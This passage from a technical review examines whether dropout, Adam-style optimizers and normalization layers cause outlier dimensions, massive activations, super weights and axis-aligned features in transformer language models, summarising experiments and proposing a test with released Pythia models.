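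Their most useful result about dropout comes from the 125-million-parameter OPT model. They removed dropout and trained one copy with AdamW and another with SOAP, at the same maximum learning rate. Kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1 on their measure, was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. The SOAP model also had lower perplexity, 14.80 compared with 15.40. Large outliers therefore appeared without dropout and mostly disappeared when only the optimizer changed.

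Raising ε also weakens Adam's scaling, without rotating anything. If ε is much larger than √v_i, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. He et al. found that raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁴ steadily reduced outliers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cut the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but training became much slower.

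#### Shared directions and single coordinates

Changing the optimizer seems to move the large values off the axes rather than remove what they represent. He and colleagues use an identity that links the similarity between tokens to the size of single coordinates. Let x_a be the residual vector of token a, and let c_i list the values of coordinate i on all n tokens. If the average squared value is 1, then

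Σ (x_a·x_b)² = n²d × kurtosis + Σ (c_i·c_j)²

The left side measures the similarity between token vectors, summed over all pairs of tokens. The last sum measures how strongly pairs of different coordinates vary together. Similarity between tokens must therefore appear either as a few large coordinates or as correlations between coordinates.

Suppose there are two coordinates and every token has the vector (√2, 0). Both sides equal 4n², and the kurtosis, which is 2, accounts for all of the right side. Rotating every vector to (1, 1) leaves the left side unchanged but lowers the kurtosis to 1, and the correlation between the coordinates accounts for the rest of the right side.

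With SOAP and with AdaFactor in Shampoo's coordinates, the tokens' vectors were even more similar than with ordinary AdamW or AdaFactor, but kurtosis was low because nearly all of that similarity appeared as correlations between coordinates. The networks still had strong directions shared by many tokens, but they no longer aligned with single axes.

#### Normalization and outlier size

Adam alone is not enough to produce extreme outliers. Elhage and colleagues had changed the normalization layers but kept them. A transformer block designed by He and colleagues omits the usual normalization before the attention and MLP computations. To keep training stable, they scaled down what each block adds to the residual stream and normalized two internal vectors of the attention heads. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW on 6 billion tokens, peak kurtosis was below 10, compared with over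 600 for the standard design, and the two designs had about the same loss.

He et al. conclude that the extreme outliers in large models come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately. This is consistent with the rotation experiments, because normalization can contribute to how large the shared directions grow even if it has no preferred axes, while the optimizer aligns them with particular coordinates.

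### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients and factors the average into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotation-like matrices and Σ is a diagonal matrix of sizes. It then uses UVᵀ as the update, which has equal size along the directions given by U and V rather than along the coordinate axes. Rotating the gradient by R changes the update to RUVᵀ, so Muon's steps rotate with the coordinates, as SGD's do.

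The largest test is by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and reported an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. When compressed to 4 bits, their model averaged 35.7 over ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. The new training method took only about 2% longer.

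Besides using Muon, Park and colleagues used a single normalization gain and added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread out large values, so the comparison doesn't show how much Muon contributed. The extra matrix may matter because developers often use Muon only for the matrices inside the blocks and keep Adam for the embeddings, which would leave one source of axis-dependent updates.

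*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, gives weaker support. Its Muon-trained models had lower activation kurtosis than its Adam-trained ones on four benchmarks, but slightly higher on another. The weights had similar distributions under both optimizers, so the differences were not due to a few unusually large weights. The paper calls its analysis a first step and leaves the causal explanation to future work.

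### Dropout rates in the optimizer experiments

Few of the optimizer experiments report a dropout rate, which limits what they can show about dropout.

| Experiment | Large outliers | Little or no sign of outliers | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 200 million parameters | original model | residual stream of both rotated models | not stated |
| Stories model, 12 million parameters | Adam | SGD with momentum | not stated |
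| Kaul and colleagues, 130 million parameters | Adam, RMSProp | SGD, OrthoAdam with softmax-1 | not stated in the main text |
| He and colleagues, models of program code | AdamW, AdaFactor | SOAP, AdaFactor in Shampoo's coordinates | not stated |
| He and colleagues, OPT copies | AdamW | SOAP | removed |
| Park and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | Adam | Muon with two other changes | not stated in the abstract |

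The OPT copies and Pythia show that dropout isn't necessary for outlier dimensions. Dropout may still contribute to them, but the OPT copies provide no evidence that it does, since the standard design had a higher kurtosis without dropout (46.7) than with it (25.6).

The most direct way to test whether dropout is sufficient to produce outlier dimensions would be to measure kurtosis in a model trained with SGD and a known rate of sublayer-output dropout. If the kurtosis stayed near 3, dropout at that rate would not be enough. The SGD models above may have been trained with this kind of dropout, but they can't be used for this test because their dropout rates are unknown.

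Two OPT variants trained with AdamW and dropout had low kurtosis. It was 3.6 for the block design that He et al. developed and trained, and 4.5 for a design with a gate on each attention head, which lets the head contribute nothing. Neither model developed large outliers, which is evidence that dropout is not sufficient to cause them. Both values were above 1, though, so some coordinates were still larger than others.

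Outlier dimensions also align with the basis in a different way from a neuron that responds to French. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't represent any meaningful property of the text, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. The network still needs them, since removing them damages it. An explanation of outliers may not explain the slight alignment of labelled features with residual coordinates. Testing that would require repeating de Varda and colleagues' comparison on models trained with SGD or SOAP.

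All these experiments measured the residual stream, not MLP neurons. If the activation function is the main cause of neuron alignment, a model trained with SGD and no dropout should still have interpretable neurons, even though its residual coordinates would be no more special than random directions.

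## Massive activations in Llama and other models

Outlier dimensions are large on many tokens, but some other residual coordinates are ordinary on almost every token and extremely large on one or two. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these extreme values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their working definition is a value above 100 in magnitude that is also at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's residual stream.

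| Model | Four largest values | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first period or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" |

*Magnitudes from Sun and colleagues. In the 13B model, only the two largest values count as massive.*

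Massive activations occur at the same coordinates for every text. In Llama 2 7B they appear in the second layer, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. Using almost the same criterion as Dettmers and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them contained a massive activation.

These values are closely tied to the axes, as a rough calculation shows. The two largest values in Llama 2 7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, so a token with both has a residual vector about 2,970 long. A random rotation would spread that length over all 4,096 coordinates, giving each a typical magnitude of about 46. The largest coordinate would then be only five or six times the median in magnitude.

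### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the model uses these values, Sun and colleagues changed them only in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity became too large to represent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these values to be large but doesn't need them to vary with the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as biases, which are fixed numbers a network adds regardless of the input.

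*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on more models, including two families trained with dropout.

| Model | Dropout | Original perplexity | Perplexity with massive activations at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.1 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | probably none | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo 7B | not established here | 7.14 | 15,550 |
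| Mistral 7B | not established here | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Falcon 7B | not established here | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | not established here | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | not established here | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | not established here | 5.76 | no massive activations found |

*Results on WikiText from Owen and colleagues, with a marker that opens each text.*

GPT-2 and OPT have massive activations but perform almost as well when these are zeroed. Dropout may not be the reason, though Lad and colleagues suspected that it made GPT-2's layers more redundant. The two Gemma 3 models presumably had the same dropout settings, yet they differ from each other just as sharply in how much zeroing harms them. Owen and colleagues found no clear rule for which models are harmed, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where the values rise suddenly in early layers and then stay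 constant. In OPT the values build up over many layers, so later layers may restore what the experimenters removed. If so, the small effect of zeroing them once doesn't show that OPT can do without them.

The GPT-2 architecture develops massive activations with or without dropout. The original GPT-2 was trained with dropout and has them. Owen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version with a dropout rate of 0, and it developed them in its second layer. Sun and colleagues also found them in a GPT-2 they trained with the default settings of nanoGPT, a public training program whose documentation on Mintlify lists a default dropout rate of 0.

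Pythia, which was trained without dropout, also has massive activations. The numerical thresholds for identifying them don't suit small models, so McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, instead measured how far the largest coordinates stand out on the affected token. In the fully trained Pythia-410M, three of 1,024 coordinates account for 99% of the squared length of that token's residual vector. Dropout is therefore not necessary for extreme concentration on a few residual coordinates.

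### From a large value to a fixed bias

Most of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from Llama-style models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced it through the network:

1. **Attention prepares the token.** The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular trigger direction. At least 98% of vocabulary items develop massive activations when placed first, in all seven models tested. Periods and line breaks get a similar treatment because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.
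2. **An early MLP block amplifies it.** For these tokens, SiLU passes its input almost unchanged, so each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input. The block's output at a massive coordinate k is then approximately λ_k(s·x)², where x is the normalized input, s is the trigger direction and λ_k is a very large number. Doubling the component along s quadruples the output. The massive coordinates share almost the same s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.
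3. **The residual stream carries the values forward.** Later blocks add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to these coordinates, until one or a few blocks near the end write the opposite values and cancel them.
4. **Normalization makes the vector nearly constant.** With values of 2,557 and −1,507, the root mean square of the vector is about 46. RMSNorm divides by this number, which gives about 55 and −32 on the two massive coordinates and about 0.004 on a coordinate that was 0.2. The token's identity has almost disappeared.
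5. **Attention heads use the token as a sink.** A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. The constant input produces a constant key, and in many heads it matches the other tokens' queries better than ordinary keys do. Most of the attention then goes to this token, which is called an attention sink.
6. **The sink contributes a bias.** Each head adds up value vectors, weighted by attention. The sink's value vector is also nearly constant, and Sun and colleagues found that its total contribution was almost identical for different tokens and different texts.

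The trigger for massive activations may also lie close to an axis. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coordinate of the vector entering the amplifying MLP block controls whether a token gets massive activations, and that this coordinate's position is fixed in each model.

The activation function does not cause this alignment. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of MLP block. The largest activation was 3,818 with the usual gated block and 3,369 with GELU, but it still reached 688 when each block was a single linear layer and 637 when attention replaced the MLP blocks. A nonlinear block makes the values larger and lets them appear in one step instead of building up over several layers. This fits the explanation that the Adam optimizer causes outliers to align with individual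 coordinates.

### Super weights

In some models, a single weight out of billions is largely responsible for a massive activation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. To find super weights, they looked for an early MLP block in which a neuron and an output coordinate were both extremely large, and identified the weight connecting the two.

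Setting one super weight to zero in the original Llama 7B cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised WikiText perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other very large weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined, always in the matrix that maps MLP neurons back to the residual stream.

The result agrees well with the work on massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 of the second layer to residual coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. The super weights of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B also write to coordinates with known massive activations, 4743 and 2070 respectively. Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently found unusually large weights leading to these coordinates.

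Removing a single weight from Llama 7B reduced the massive activation by 75%, so other weights supply the rest. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight acts on every token, so the rest of the loss may come from removing its effect on tokens without massive activations.

A super weight links one MLP neuron to one residual coordinate, so it shows structure in both bases. It is evidence of where the network produces a bias, but nobody has shown that neuron 7890 represents a recognizable property of the text.

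### How the values form during training

McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates on the sink token were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The architecture therefore doesn't determine which coordinates become massive. In the run they followed most closely, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the token's squared length rose from 55% to 99% as most of the other large coordinates shrank.

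The measurements also support the idea that Adam plays a role. Under weight decay, a large weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up. For the weights that write to the massive coordinates, the raw gradient was about a hundred times too weak to do this, but it was strong enough after Adam's scaling. The push was similar for large coordinates that persisted and for those that collapsed, so McClendon and colleagues could not explain the difference.

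Weight decay also limits how large the activations become. If the optimizer's upward push on an activation m falls as c/m, and the pull of weight decay grows as λm, the two balance at m = √(c/λ), so quadrupling the weight decay should halve the peak. McClendon and colleagues found approximately this relationship in a 51-million-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, Sun, Canziani and colleagues recorded a largest activation of 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it.

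Massive activations may have a second function during training. The first token receives gradients from every later token that attends to it, and normalization divides these gradients by the root mean square of the token's vector. A large vector therefore keeps the gradients from becoming very large. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed as this formula predicts, and the largest coordinate had no effect beyond that of its size. The root mean square doesn't change under rotation, so the vector would limit gradients equally well if its large values were spread over all coordinates.

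### Changes that remove them

If massive activations act as a bias, giving the network an explicit bias should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues added a learned key and a learned value to every attention head in GPT-2, giving each head a permanent attention sink outside the text. Massive activations disappeared and the loss was unchanged. Fixing the extra key and value at zero, which is equivalent to softmax-1, did not remove the massive activations.

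Adding extra keys and values doesn't always reduce massive activations. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, Owen and colleagues found a largest activation of 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them. Changing the normalization has been more reliable, for example in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
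|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra normalization after each block, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

*The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads that attend heavily to the first token.*

Normalizing a block's output prevents any single block from adding a value in the thousands to the residual stream. The OLMo family has used a related design, which may be why Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2.

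Unlike RMSNorm, Dynamic Tanh gives the residual stream a privileged basis by design, because it squashes each coordinate separately. The massive activations shrink anyway, so a privileged basis is evidently not enough to produce them. They are also less useful under Dynamic Tanh, which has no shared divisor through which one huge coordinate could suppress all the others.

Attention sinks remained common in all these models, so sinks don't require massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also disputes that massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that the two work together to keep attention from mixing tokens too much.

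Gated attention, which scales the output of attention by a number that depends on the current token, can remove both attention sinks and massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates for each head or each channel eliminated sinks and almost eliminated massive activations, with little increase in perplexity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating also reduces massive activations in Pythia-410M and a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. These experiments made values on single coordinates appear or vanish by changing a model's attention or normalization, but no experiment has yet done this by changing dropout alone.

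### Outlier dimensions that favour frequent words

The last layer has its own outlier dimensions, and these affect the output more directly. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each and recorded the residual vector from which each model predicts the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. They then set either these coordinates or all the others to zero.

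| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
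| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions bias predictions towards very common tokens. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Without them, it predicted a wider range of tokens than the full model and predicted common ones less often.

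This preference is a default that the rest of the network must outweigh to predict a different word. When Pythia correctly predicts "States", its outlier dimensions still raise the score of "the" by about as much as when it predicts "the", but the other 5,084 coordinates together raise the score of "States" by more. This default is useful because "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

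Pythia's tendency to overpredict common words came to depend on outlier dimensions during training. After 500 steps, the model already had this tendency but only one outlier dimension, and removing that dimension made no difference. Many more appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and from then on removing them reduced accuracy.

The last-layer outlier dimensions are a different mechanism from super weights. Removing a super weight makes common words more likely, while removing these dimensions makes them less likely. In Llama 7B, removing a super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and increased that of a comma tenfold.

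Pythia, trained without dropout, is one of the clearest examples of the frequent-word default, while OPT, trained with dropout, doesn't show it. This contrast isn't enough to conclude that dropout prevents the default from settling on single coordinates, because OPT also uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Gemma is the only other model of the eight that does this, and it resembles OPT. Sharing the matrix could matter at least as much as dropout, since the default works through the unembedding.

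### Aligned biases and aligned features

Replacing a coordinate with its average is a practical way to distinguish an aligned feature from an aligned bias. A coordinate that represents a feature has to vary with the text, so removing that variation should harm the model. Fixing Quirke and colleagues' German neuron at an average clearly harmed predictions on German text, but almost nothing changed when Sun and colleagues fixed the massive activations in Llama 2 at their averages.

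Massive activations carry some information, because they mark a token as the first one or as a delimiter. Sun and colleagues kept this information when they replaced the activations with averages, since they inserted the averages only at those tokens. But this is very little information for the largest values in the network to carry, and the values are the same for most words in first position.

The last-layer outlier dimensions are closer to features. Macocco and colleagues found that the values of some of them correlate with how common the predicted token is, so these dimensions may partly represent whether a common word is likely to follow. Nobody has reported the effect of setting the outlier dimensions to their averages instead of zero. If accuracy hardly fell, they would be biases in the same sense as massive activations, but if it fell a lot, they would be features on single residual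 coordinates.

Neither kind of bias needs to lie on an axis to work, because later matrices can pick out any direction in the residual stream. The alignment therefore doesn't imply that the network benefits from storing information in individual coordinates.

These biases also occupy very few coordinates, just two of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B and 36 of 5,120 in the last layer of Pythia 12B. For the thousands of other coordinates, the best evidence of aligned features is still the slight advantage over random rotations that de Varda and colleagues found.

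## Training runs that vary dropout

Released models differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate the effect of dropout. Better evidence comes from training the same model several times and changing only the dropout rate. Several groups have done this with language models, for example to make models easier to compress or to find out whether dropout still helps pretraining. None of the experiments below measured individual MLP neurons, so their results are only indirect evidence about the neuron basis.

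### Compression at four dropout rates

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-style model with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. They applied dropout only to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, before adding them to the residual stream, and not to the embeddings. All four runs used the AdamW optimizer, GELU activations, a weight decay of 0.1 and the same web text. Each run lasted 75,000 steps, or at most about 39 billion tokens.

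Ahmadian and colleagues then quantized the models, storing weights and activations as 8-bit integers, and measured how much accuracy changed. Large activations make this harder because the largest value sets the size of the rounding steps. Their method uses a separate scale for each token's vector and for each column of a weight matrix:

XW ≈ s_x ⊙ (X_Q W_Q) ⊙ s_w

Here X holds one row of activations per token, W holds the weights, X_Q and W_Q are the rounded versions, and s_x and s_w are the scales. Separate scales keep one unusual token from making the rounding of the others less accurate, but they give little protection against an outlier dimension, which is large in the vectors of many tokens.

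Suppose a token's 4,096 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest is then about 3.8, and each of the 127 steps is worth 0.03. If one coordinate rises to 60, each step is worth 0.47, so rounding errors on the other coordinates become about 16 times as large. A random rotation would spread the 60 over all the coordinates and reduce the step to about 0.04. The damage from rounding therefore depends on the axes. A large loss after quantization is a sign of extreme values on single coordinates, but only a rough one, because rounding the weights also does some damage.

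| Dropout | Average score before | Average score after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.93 | 66.11 | +0.32% |
| 0.1 | 64.96 | 65.14 | +0.31% |
| 0.4 | 64.17 | 63.98 | −0.27% |
| 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 | −0.57% |

*Results on eight tasks from Ahmadian and colleagues. The last column is the average of the percentage changes on each task.*

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that higher dropout leads to a larger drop in accuracy after quantization. The results for the four models follow that order, but the differences are small. The two models with the least dropout scored slightly higher after quantization, which is probably noise. At a rate of 0.4, the decline comes entirely from the test set of COPA, a task that asks for the likely cause or effect of an event. The changes on the other seven tasks average out to about zero. The decline at 0.8 is more consistent, since six of the eight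 scores fell and none rose. However, that model was already close to guessing on some tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Other training choices mattered at least as much as dropout. Ahmadian and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to completion without dropout. Its average change over the eight tasks, calculated in the same way, was −0.64%, a slightly larger drop than at a dropout rate of 0.8 in the shorter runs. The number format used in training had a larger effect. With a weight decay of 0.01, the average change was +0.77% for a model trained in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of sizes, and −1.73% for one trained in fp16, which covers a narrower range.

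These runs also show that comparing released models can be misleading. On three tasks, the performance of OPT's 66-billion-parameter model fell by about 42% after 8-bit quantization, while that of a 52-billion-parameter model that Ahmadian and colleagues trained without dropout fell by 0.01%. OPT used a dropout rate of 0.1, which made no measurable difference in the controlled runs. Dropout might still matter in larger models or over longer training, but the difference in number format is a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

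### Outlier dimensions at each rate

Ahmadian and colleagues also counted outlier dimensions, using three thresholds. They counted a dimension only if it met the threshold in each of 20 random samples of web text.

The first threshold was a magnitude of 6, taken from Dettmers and colleagues along with their minimum shares of layers and token positions. No coordinate in any of the 6-billion-parameter models met these criteria. The second threshold was lower, at 4.2, the value at which the smallest fully trained model had exactly one outlier dimension. The third was four standard deviations above the mean.

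| Dropout | Above 6 | Above 4.2 | Above the relative threshold | Token positions affected | Layers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 33.0% | 36.9% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 44.9% | 42.9% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19.2% | 25% |

*The last two columns use the relative threshold. Ahmadian and colleagues list the run without dropout under its number format and weight decay.*

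If a token's coordinates were normally distributed, any given coordinate would pass the relative threshold on well under 1% of tokens. In the model trained without dropout, two coordinates passed it on a third of tokens, which is a sign of structure aligned with the axes. At a dropout rate of 0.4 there were still two such coordinates, but they passed the threshold on more tokens. At 0.8 there was one.

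Dropout applied directly to residual coordinates thus did not increase the number of outlier dimensions. This agrees with He and colleagues, who trained two copies of OPT and found lower kurtosis (their measure of how far a few coordinates stand out) in the one with dropout. Neither result is precise. Ahmadian and colleagues report one run at each rate, so a difference of one outlier dimension could easily be chance.

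The counts of outlier dimensions also depend heavily on the length of training. The fully trained 6-billion-parameter model had the same settings as the shorter run without dropout, but it had seven outlier dimensions by the relative threshold instead of two, and they affected 65.5% of token positions. Dropout could therefore have an effect that these runs were too short to show.

Ahmadian and colleagues saw no clear link between the number of outlier dimensions and the accuracy lost to quantization. Among the models that varied dropout, the one with dropout of 0.8 had the fewest outlier dimensions but lost the most accuracy. A model with very low weight decay and no limit on gradient size had two outlier dimensions, the same as the model with dropout of 0.1, yet lost 1.36%. The two measures clearly agree only for the model trained in fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01, which had eight outlier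 dimensions and the largest loss overall.

If the trend with dropout is real, something other than outlier dimensions must therefore explain it. One possibility is the learned gains in LayerNorm, which multiply each residual coordinate separately. If dropout made these gains more uneven, the axes would differ slightly in a way that outlier counts miss. Ahmadian and colleagues found that, within each set of runs, the models that lost more accuracy generally had more uneven gains in many layers. However, they illustrate this pattern only for the two number formats and don't explain why dropout would make the gains more uneven.

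The toy models predict that features cluster on the axes at dropout rates above about 0.5, and only one of the four runs, at 0.8, is in that range. Its single outlier dimension doesn't support the prediction, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because a coordinate could represent one feature perfectly and never take an extreme value. Testing the prediction would require applying de Varda and colleagues' method at each dropout rate, comparing how well coordinates and random directions match labelled features.

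A difference in outliers between Pythia and a model trained with dropout could easily come from the number format. EleutherAI's documentation for Pythia, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, lists fp16 for every size except the 1-billion-parameter model, which used bf16 because its loss jumped in fp16 and did not recover. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs with a weight decay of 0.01, switching from bf16 to fp16 raised the number of outlier dimensions from zero to eight.

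### Performance with and without dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning varied the dropout rate in BERT and in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass over its data, as is usual for large language models. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

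They also tested "early dropout", which uses dropout only in the first part of training. It did worse than no dropout. These results fit the scores that Ahmadian and colleagues recorded before quantization, which fell with every increase in the dropout rate.

Dropout can still help when a model sees the same data many times. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes ordinary language models trained for several passes over the same text, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in either the attention or the MLP layers. Without dropout, the loss on new text eventually rose. Attention dropout of 0.1 prevented this but hardly improved scores on two reasoning tests. MLP dropout of 0.1 or 0.3 substantially improved both the loss and the scores, but 0.5 was too high.

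A model trained with dropout on a single pass over the data is usually worse than one trained without it, so any difference in its neurons might come from its poorer performance instead of from dropout itself. The runs on repeated data separate dropout in the MLP layers from dropout in attention, which most comparisons do not. Comparing the neurons from these runs would be informative about alignment, particularly if the MLP dropout acted on the hidden layer and not only on the block's output.

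### Editing facts in BERT

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change a fact stored in a trained model. They did this only for BERT, using two methods.

MEND changes the model's weights, usually in only a few layers. Ordinary training on a single corrected fact tends to disturb other facts, so MEND uses small additional networks, trained in advance, to turn the gradient for each weight matrix into a more targeted change. ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns a small adjustment that it applies to the model's internal vectors as the model processes a text.

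MEND worked better on models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked equally well on both kinds of model. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact. An edit that changes one copy would leave the others in place.

This explanation is plausible for sublayer-output dropout, which is unlikely to remove copies written by different blocks at once. It would also fit Lad and colleagues' finding that deleting a layer usually harms GPT-2 less than Pythia. The ReFT result may fit too, since an adjustment made after all the copies are written could override them together.

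However, the copies are inferred from how well editing worked, and nobody has counted them. Models trained without dropout were also better overall, so they might be easier to edit for reasons unrelated to the copies.

Even if the copies exist, we can infer little from them about single neurons. A model could store a fact on one neuron in each of three layers, giving it three copies and perfect alignment with the neuron basis. It could also store each copy as a pattern across thousands of neurons. In both cases, the fact would survive an edit to one layer.

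MEND edits can't easily show whether a fact lies on one neuron or is spread over many, because changing a weight matrix doesn't require the fact to lie on an axis. Suppose a fact produces the hidden vector u, with length 1, and the edit adds the matrix δuᵀ to the weights that take u as input. The output for that fact changes by δ(u·u) = δ, and the output for another fact with hidden vector w changes by δ(u·w). Rotating the hidden layer leaves both dot products the same, so the edit would have the same effect and side effects whether u lay on one neuron or was spread evenly over all of them.

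The same is true of ReFT, which learns the directions it adjusts. A more direct experiment would remove neurons one at a time and count how many can be removed before the model no longer produces a given fact. Repeating this with random directions, in models trained at several dropout rates, would show how many copies of the fact there are and whether they align with individual neurons.

### Predictions for a direct test

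No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured neuron selectivity, universality or kurtosis in language models trained at different dropout rates. The closest is *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which trained small networks on parity problems rather than language.

It isn't obvious which result to expect. If the basic argument for dropout is right, neurons should become more selective as the rate rises. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models, uses Marshall and Kirchner's argument about redundancy to suggest the opposite, that dropout discourages neurons with a single meaning. Both arguments apply most directly to dropout on the neurons themselves. Dropout on sublayer outputs may have no effect on MLP neurons.

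### Using the released Pythia models

Public models already allow a first attempt at the test. EleutherAI's 160-million-parameter model *pythia-160m-alldropout* seems, from its name, to have been trained with every available kind of dropout, and its companion *pythia-160m-attndropout* with dropout only on attention. Neither comes with a description or a stated dropout rate.

For comparison without dropout, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine additional copies of each of five small Pythia models, trained from different random seeds. Including the original, there are ten copies of Pythia-160M, all trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile.

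A researcher would first need to confirm that the two variants differ from the standard model as their names suggest. They could do this by switching dropout on while measuring the loss, first on the attention weights and then on the block outputs. If a model was trained with one of these kinds of dropout, switching that kind on should raise its loss much less than it raises the standard Pythia's. This test should show where dropout was applied during training, though it would not give the exact rate.

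The main comparison could then adapt Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation, which measures how much better the best single neuron in another model matches a given neuron than the best random mixture does:

1. Take the original Pythia-160M as a reference, with its 36,864 neurons.
2. Calculate the excess correlation of each reference neuron with each of the nine other standard copies. The spread of results shows how much they vary without any change in dropout.
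3. Calculate it again with each dropout variant in place of a standard copy.
4. For each reference neuron, also fit a linear combination of all the neurons in a layer of the other model, and record how well it predicts the reference neuron on new text.

If dropout aligns features with neurons, more reference neurons should have a close match among single neurons in the "alldropout" model than in the standard copies, and fewer should if dropout spreads features out. The fourth step is needed because a missing match could also mean that the dropout model never learned the feature. When a combination of neurons predicts the reference neuron well but no single neuron does, the model has learned the feature but spread it across several neurons.

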